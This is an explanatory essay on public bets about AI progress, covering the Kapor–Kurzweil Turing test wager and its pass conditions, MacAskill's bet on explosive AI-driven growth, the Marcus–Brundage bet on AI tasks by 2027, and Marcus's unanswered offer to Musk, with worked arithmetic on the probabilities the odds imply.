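A bet makes both sides agree on what would count as being wrong. Kapor and Kurzweil made theirs in 2002, with *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) putting the stakes at $20,000. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each exchange text messages with one computer and three people, spending two hours on each, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must meet two conditions:

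- at least two of the three judges take it for a human;
- when the judges rank all four from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes the Turing test before the end of 2029. A three-person committee settles the details. One member represents each bettor, and those two choose the third.

The bet's rules proved useful in 2014, when some people claimed that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had passed an easier test than the one in the bet, and Kurzweil, who stood to win the bet, found the program lacking. Forecasters on a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020) have since put the chance that a computer will pass the bet's test at 85 percent.

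The odds of a bet also indicate what the bettors believe. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 that American output per person, after inflation, would rise by at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count, and excludes AI systems from the population. MacAskill's side breaks even at a probability of 20 percent (60,000 ÷ 300,000). Anyone who takes that side to make money should think the chance is higher than 20 percent, and probably much higher, because the winnings would arrive when everyone was getting richer and an extra dollar mattered less.

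A bet can also show strong confidence. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten difficult tasks. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage will give $20,000 if it can't. Brundage therefore has to be more than about 91 percent sure of winning to expect to come out ahead.

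People who accept bets are also a self-selected group, since anyone can decline. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a bet on Musk's date for AGI, and other experts added money until the pool reached $500,000. Musk had not replied when Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described the offer. His silence is weak evidence of what he believed, because $500,000 is a small sum for someone so rich.
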